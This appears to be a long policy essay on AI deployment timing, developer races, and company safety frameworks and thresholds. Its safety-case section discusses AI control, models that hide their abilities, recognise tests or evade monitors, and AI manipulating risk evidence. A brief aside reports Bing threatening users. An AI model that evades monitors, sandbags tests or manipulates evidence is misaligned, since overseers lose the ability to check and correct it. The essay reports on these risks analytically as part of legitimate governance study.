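The sector should adopt the technology once the chance that it is harmful drops below 4 percent. If the new technology grows at 4 percent a year instead, that threshold falls to 2.7 percent. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), limits this result to damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

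Companies may adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If regulators can't do that, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is lower may still help. A careful developer could voluntarily follow the same order, starting with uses where mistakes do little harm and customers can easily stop using the technology.

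*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) raises the main objection to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which society learns about harm at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and points out that if people instead learn only through use, they learn nothing by waiting.

In Gans's model there are two periods. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but does 4 of damage if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Someone who ignored learning would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. But if full adoption reveals the truth and people can then stop, it is worth trying AI up to a 39 percent chance of harm. (Gans's printed formula would give 61 percent, but it has a minus sign where his own payoffs imply a plus.)

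If adoption is irreversible, Gans also finds reasons for caution, though a small amount of use can still be worthwhile because people learn from it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his point as the condition that people must be able to learn about the harms during any pause.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Which model fits probably depends on the harm. A developer can't find every way a drug-ordering system confuses staff on a busy ward without using it there, so a small trial is better than waiting. A trial doesn't work when the harm is a catastrophe that nobody could undo. The timing rule, like Acemoglu and Lensman's model, has the weakness of assuming that risk falls while the system is unused.

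### Safety as a handicap

Race models drop the assumption that one planner chooses when to deploy. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

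The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e. The leader therefore can't go above Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.5 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of only 0.5, it can choose full safety.

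More teams make disaster more likely, and so does more information about who is ahead. The table shows both effects under full enmity, when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Average chance if everybody knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 61% |

If the team in second place knows how far behind it is, it can work out how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to prevent that. If nobody knows who is ahead, cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning only a little.

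The model suggests that a leader should use a large lead to be more careful and shouldn't disclose its exact progress. But teams in the model can't stop, merge or verify a promise. The model also treats all safety work as a handicap, although some of it makes a system more useful, as InstructGPT showed. Competition gives companies less reason to cut that kind of work. The model also leaves out the fact that secrecy about progress makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer is doing.

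### Racing at an expected loss

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), explains why companies might continue a race they expect to end badly. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but firms keep racing.

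Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so if others are going to race anyway, the firm may as well try to win.

The timing rule gives a similar result if the rivals' systems are dangerous too. Let q be the chance that a rival's system causes a catastrophe. The waiting developer then loses qL on average when a rival deploys, instead of getting zero, and the accepted risk becomes

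p = ((d + h)B + hqL) / ((d + h + k)(B + L))

The table below uses the earlier numbers and assumes that each rival deploys at a rate of 0.1 per year with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. It shows how a cutoff can arise, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive theirs differently.

| Rivals | Accepted risk | Wait | Expected value when the developer deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 6.2 years | +0.91 |
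| 1 | 5.1% | 2.7 years | +0.49 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 1.8 years | +0.19 |
| 3 | 10.5% | 1.3 years | −0.05 |
| 5 | 13.8% | 0.7 years | −0.38 |

With three or more rivals, the developer deploys a system it expects to do more harm than good, because it expects even more harm if a rival goes first. Every developer could reason this way about the others. The calculation assumes that the first deployment ends the race. If a rival can still deploy its dangerous system afterwards, going first adds a second risk, and there is much less reason to hurry.

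*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds something similar in a model where firms choose between investing now and keeping the option to wait. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy quickly at an expected loss. It proposes making firms pay for the harm they cause. The paper argues that this would deter deployments that risk extinction, even though no court could collect damages afterward, because the same alignment failures would also cause smaller disasters that firms would have to pay for.

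In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, the others should slow down as well. A public project that puts safety first can have the same effect. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may go partly to safety, so restricting computing power could increase the risk.

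The cutoff depends on how much firms value winning and how dangerous they think AGI is, so we can't determine from the model alone whether today's industry is above it. The model also assumes that whoever is first wins an enormous prize, which may not hold if several companies can sell similar systems.

### Whether rivals want to slow down

People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing may bring less benefit than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the rate h in the timing rule depends partly on how the leader acts. In the last table, a leader whose haste made two rivals as fast as five would accept a risk of almost 14 percent instead of 8 percent.

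Karnofsky objects to the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025 after he had joined Anthropic, he strongly rejects the idea that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some developers race by choice, perhaps because they consider the danger small or the prize very large. Being able to make binding agreements would help developers who want to slow down, but it wouldn't make the others sign. Those developers would slow down only if evidence changed their minds or a law required it.

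Governments might not be more cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought their country would otherwise fall behind a rival.

### When many groups can build it

The race models have a limited number of competitors. But Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes a scenario in which a very large number of people pass the capability threshold, and so can build unsafe AGI, before anyone reaches the safe capability threshold.

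Bergal thinks this is particularly likely under these conditions: safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI; progress depends more on software than on computing power; the computing power available to individuals grows quickly; unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing methods than safe AGI; and organisations can't keep their software secret for long, perhaps because of poor security or because others are willing to use extortion.

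She extrapolates from machine learning in 2020, when large organisations made most of the advances but small teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also states her first condition, that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build. The other conditions are less certain. If AGI takes a huge amount of computing power even after others know how to build it, only a few organisations will be able to build it, and governments could find them more easily.

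The number of groups matters because a single unsafe deployment is enough to cause harm. Suppose each group has a 1 percent chance per year of deploying an unsafe system. With ten groups, there is a 54 percent chance that none does so during the 6.2 years that the careful developer wanted to wait. With 100 groups, the chance is 0.2 percent. Even if 90 of the 100 kept an agreement to hold back, there would be a 46 percent chance that one of the other ten deployed.

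A careful leader in this scenario can't solve the problem by delaying its own system. It should also protect its software from theft and be careful about what it publishes, since every leak can add to the number of groups. Bergal suggests investing in security and secrecy, but notes that openness helps organisations recruit. If software spreads regardless of what one company does, the leader's secrecy only delays the spread.

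Bergal also mentions the possibility that someone builds safe AGI first but can't use it to protect people from unsafe systems that appear soon afterwards. The leader would then have reached the safe capability threshold for its own system without making the world much safer.

### Deploying to defend

Karnofsky describes a "deployment problem" facing a leading developer that is close to building an extremely powerful AI system. Deploying the system too soon could cause a global catastrophe, but if the developer waits too long, somebody less cautious may deploy one first. He compares this to a race through a minefield where one mine endangers all the runners.

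He answers that cautious developers together need enough power to contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe. Cautious developers that gave up AI altogether would probably end up with weaker systems than the others and couldn't contain them. So they should deploy only when a catastrophe is unlikely, but then do it urgently. Their systems could find and repair security flaws before a hostile system exploited them, help with safety research and watch for dangerous projects elsewhere.

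Delaying a defensive deployment leaves people unprotected for longer, which can justify accepting more risk, but only to the extent that the system really protects them. An AI that repairs software, for example, does little against an engineered biological virus. A developer may also be able to reduce the risk and keep much of the benefit by offering the protective uses only to a few trusted organisations.

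Karnofsky thinks that, in principle, a developer should deploy if the risk of not deploying is greater. He acknowledges that companies will be biased towards believing their own systems are safer than everybody else's. Under the formula with h = 0.5, a developer that thinks rivals' systems have a 5 percent risk of catastrophe should accept a 7.4 percent risk in its own. If it thinks their risk is 20 percent, it should accept 13.8 percent. A company that overestimates its rivals' risk by this much would therefore accept almost twice as much risk in its own system.

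Karnofsky also warns that making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work than making it robustly safe. Training may hide dangerous behaviour instead of removing it. A company could then think it had reached the safe capability threshold because its customers had no complaints.

### Using a lead and slowing rivals

A leader can pause without anyone's agreement, at least until a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself, but he estimates that any current lead is only a few months. With k at 0.5, a six-month pause would reduce a 20 percent risk to 15.6 percent. With the faster progress he assumes just after AGI becomes available, the risk would fall to about 13 percent. Both figures are still above the 10 percent at which deployment breaks even in the illustration. A short lead is therefore most useful if the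 leader also uses the time to persuade its rivals to join the pause.

Rivals put less pressure on the leader if they deploy more slowly or make their systems safer. With h = 0.5 and a 20 percent risk in rivals' systems, the leader accepts a 13.8 percent risk. This drops to 9.4 percent if an agreement halves the rate at which rivals deploy, and to 9.5 percent if they keep their pace but halve the risk in their systems. Sharing safety methods with rivals can therefore help a careful leader about as much as slowing them down, and it may be easier to arrange because rivals give up less. Karnofsky recommends sharing such methods widely but being more selective about information that helps others build powerful systems.

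A longer pause probably needs governments. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less cautious countries or into secret military projects, or a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to try again when a pause would do more good. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance more suddenly afterwards. A pause might also become permanent and deny people the benefits of AI. Monitoring strict enough to prevent cheating could also give a government the power to control its citizens.

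These problems make the timing and form of a pause important, but coordination may still be possible. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. This would require much less trust than a permanent ban, and each side could resume if it caught the other cheating. Some companies already make their commitments depend on what their rivals do, so even an informal understanding between them could affect when they deploy.

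## How company safety frameworks use thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The frameworks follow the if-then pattern Karnofsky described, and each leaves the company some room to respond to what its rivals do.

### The common rule

A company starts with a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a danger threshold, which is the level of ability at which a model could seriously contribute to that harm. It then tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards that meet a stated standard. In the strictest form of the rule, the company withholds the model until those safeguards are in place.

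In the symbols used earlier, a system is within the risk limit if r(x, m) ≤ r*. No company can calculate r reliably for a catastrophe, so the rule instead uses two things that people can check, the model's dangerous ability y and its safeguards m. The company may deploy the model if y is below the danger threshold y*, or if m meets the required standard M. The danger threshold marks the point where use becomes unsafe without extra safeguards, and meeting M stands in for safe capability. If the company sets y* too high or M too low, it can follow the rule exactly and still exceed the risk limit.

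The rule does not cover V(x), the value of the model's work, which companies leave to their product teams and customers to judge. It also does not cover most ordinary errors, such as those of the drug-dosing system, because the harm they cause is not severe enough. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Companies test models only at intervals, so a warning has to come before a model reaches the threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the company tested a model whenever its effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that only just passed would need six times its effective compute to reach the threshold. By the next test, the model would have at most four times as much, so it would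 still be short by a factor of 1.5.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, according to its published history of the policy, it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). The company began to require an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

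OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It sets two danger thresholds in each category. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones.

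| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
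| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. OpenAI also uses the thresholds as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical capability.

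OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. This is a marginal-risk rule, so, as described earlier, a single careless developer can lower the standard for everyone, although the announcement would at least let outsiders see it happening.

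Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the company takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model has reached one, the developers prepare a safety case, and a governance body inside the company has to approve that case before general release. In an earlier version, from February 2025, the company said its use of these protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

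The companies disagree on which abilities need a threshold. In 2025, DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi finds OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing, noting that its first framework had set a Critical level for models persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act against their own interests. If the first framework was right that such a model would be dangerous, it would still be dangerous under the new criteria.

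### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has four danger thresholds. Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in the system cards it publishes with new models.

| Danger threshold | What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintain or improve its current classifiers, access controls, jailbreak testing and security |
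| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and share warnings with policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the AI's abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring and the level of risk |
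| Automated research and development (R&D) | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects, test alignment and obtain outside review |

For each threshold, Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and misalignment but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated R&D. The industry recommendations are therefore the better equivalent of M, and Anthropic may deploy a model that does not meet them.

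Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. This brings the policy closer to a direct judgement about risk than a simple threshold rule would. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have to approve. (The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose part of its board.)

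### What happened to the pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier rule was much stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the next level of safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing more. Anthropic described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and the commitment applied regardless of what rivals did.

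In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments apply when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated R&D threshold.

- If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
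- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and that it could copy at similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay in order to do so.

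Anthropic is not required to delay if even one competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards, or if its own model has crossed only a weapons threshold. This resembles the timing rule in the last section, where a developer accepts little risk when it is alone and much more when it has dangerous rivals. Anthropic can still pause when it is not required to, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

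Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation has not arisen yet. It also says that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it.

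Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, sees the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as abandoning any promise to slow down or stop alone when the company can't show that the risk is low enough. The blogger thezvi lists his objections in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than retain promises it won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

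Anthropic's argument supports an exception for careless rivals better than it supports dropping the general rule. The company could have kept its pledge until the situation it feared arose. Under the old policy, it needed adequate safeguards before it could proceed, but now it has to stop only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Such evidence is hard to get because companies keep their unreleased models secret. The old pledge was less firm than it sounded, though, because Anthropic could always rewrite the policy.

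In place of the pledge, Anthropic sets public goals for its safety work and grades itself on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed in February 2026 to build, by January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It reported in October that it had met this goal, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Outsiders can see whether the company claims to have met such a goal, but meeting it does not show that any model is within a risk limit.

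### From inability to safeguards

The two ways to satisfy the common rule need different safety cases. If the model's capability is below the danger threshold (y < y*), the developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm. Once the model passes the threshold, the developer has to argue that the safeguards work.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that developers can use as models become more capable. With an inability argument, the developer shows that the model could not cause a catastrophe. With a control argument, the developer shows that measures such as monitoring and restricted access would prevent one. If the model could overcome those measures, the developer needs a trustworthiness argument, which shows that the model will behave well even though it could do great harm. If a system is too powerful for people to judge, the developer might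 defer to other AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

The evidence gets harder to collect as developers move from arguing inability to arguing control and then trustworthiness. For an inability argument, testers try to draw out the model's full ability and show that it still fails. For a control argument, they attack the safeguards, and one successful attack can overturn the case. A trustworthiness argument requires evidence of how the model behaves when it detects no monitoring, which is difficult to get if the model can recognise a test. Under Anthropic's policy on misalignment, a simple case based on limited abilities is similarly enough at first, but later cases are expected to need monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive.

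Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines several of these arguments. The company first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and finally that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Each claim offers some assurance in case another is wrong.

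The strength of such a case depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of strong hidden abilities, a 1 percent chance of severe misalignment and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards fail, and that a catastrophe requires all three. If they are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.4, or 2 in 10,000. But a misaligned model that hides its abilities from testers might also be good at evading monitors. If the three always failed together when the least likely one did, the risk would be 1 percent, or fifty times as high. (The figures are invented.)

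Anthropic also had Claude review this risk assessment. The review may catch mistakes, but it can't establish whether Claude is trustworthy. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind such assessments, and that people would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

### Thresholds that are hard to apply

It can be difficult to tell when a company has reached a capability threshold, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

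In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling the researchers' output isn't enough to achieve this. Even if AI raised the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to ninefold, with computing power still growing threefold, the combined gain would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the earlier rate.

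Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI does much of the work but overall progress stays steady or slows because human progress is slowing. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that a related METR investigation estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the company's pace has at least doubled,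 although Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

A few days later, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had reported in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But the policy's commitments about delay apply to highly capable models, so it matters which models the company puts in that category.

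A vague threshold can be at least as good as a precise one. Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance partly because they could miss new risks or trigger safeguards long before there was any danger. Judgement can take account of more evidence, but then it matters who judges. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review. thezvi quotes METR as saying that it had to leave out some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk.

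The standard for safeguards can be as vague as the danger threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. Out of 100,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, safeguards that stop 99 percent let 1,000 through, while safeguards that stop 99.99 percent let ten through. OpenAI could describe either result as sufficiently minimising the risk.

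### Standards that change near a release

A company that writes its own standard can change it when a model is nearly ready. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with that level of safeguards.

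Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but because of the timing, nobody outside the company can tell whether it changed the standard because the standard was wrong or because it was hard to meet.

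When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The new policy, published less than three weeks later, has no such threshold. Anthropic must still report on misalignment risks, which was the main requirement attached to the old threshold.

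Some revision is unavoidable because companies are still learning how to test models. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes, which its board approves after consulting the trust. However, the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a weaker standard could apply to a model released the same day. A waiting period for any change that loosens the rules would answer much of this criticism and still let the company correct its mistakes.

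### Use inside the company

Frameworks that apply only at public release miss some of the most dangerous uses. A model that helps build its successor can do harm before any customer sees it. Companies have begun to cover internal use. DeepMind's 2025 framework extends safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach its capability levels for AI research. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, that framework includes misalignment during internal use, but its proposed safeguards are inadequate.

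Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an internal model if it could pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated R&D than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It can keep using the model during that time, so outsiders may learn of the risk only after weeks of use. The August report describes a review before internal deployment, but the company carries it out itself.

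Anthropic has come close to saying that autonomous AI development would be an unsafe capability. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it was considering changing its policy to keep people in control of that work.

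In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI development should slow down, but that halting it would be infeasible and undesirable. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The Straits Times article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry.

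Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Even a short wait gives researchers some time to study a model before it starts work on its successor. But a wait that ends on a fixed date is weaker than a safety standard, because it can run out before anyone has shown that the model is safe for that work.

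### What the law adds

American state laws mostly leave the choice of thresholds to the companies. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which covers part of what the early frameworks left out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

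A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep a separate document for legal compliance. When OpenAI published its version in May 2026, it explained that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current law (OpenAI, 2026). Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about internal use. If he is right, Anthropic could depart from its stricter internal practices without violating its compliance framework.

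European law comes closer to the common rule. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. The European Commission can fine developers that break the law and can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

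Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants American law to go further than California's. Under his proposals, developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test the models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also extend the 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model helps to build the next one.

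## Systems that worked but were held back

A developer that finds a useful system too dangerous to release can add safeguards, limit who gets access, or withhold it. AI companies did all three in 2026, sometimes with the same model. Their decisions suggest how an unsafe interval ends in practice, although the companies supply most of the evidence.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. During the nine-month staged release described earlier, OpenAI mostly watched for misuse, and in November it reported no strong evidence of any. In a Cornell University survey, text from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the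 full model probably added little risk from convincing fake text. Withholding it would have achieved little by then, because two other researchers had published their own version in August.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said that it had spent six months aligning the model, and that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for prohibited content. The same work made GPT-4 more accurate and easier to steer, so some of the delay would have made commercial sense even without safety concerns. The release date is also unclear, because Microsoft's Bing search engine had been running on a version of GPT-4 since February and had sent threatening messages to some users.

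### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card (244 pages of test results and other details) for a model it was not selling, and it announced no plans to sell it. Anthropic gave access to a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members were to use the model to strengthen existing software. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model's listing on Amazon's cloud service, describes a "gated research preview" that gives priority to defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

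Anthropic narrowed access so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool for finding them.

On 9 June, just nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had initially considered existing safeguards insufficient. Mythos Preview itself remained limited to the Glasswing partners.

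### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers is therefore likely to reach something in the margin rather than something dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

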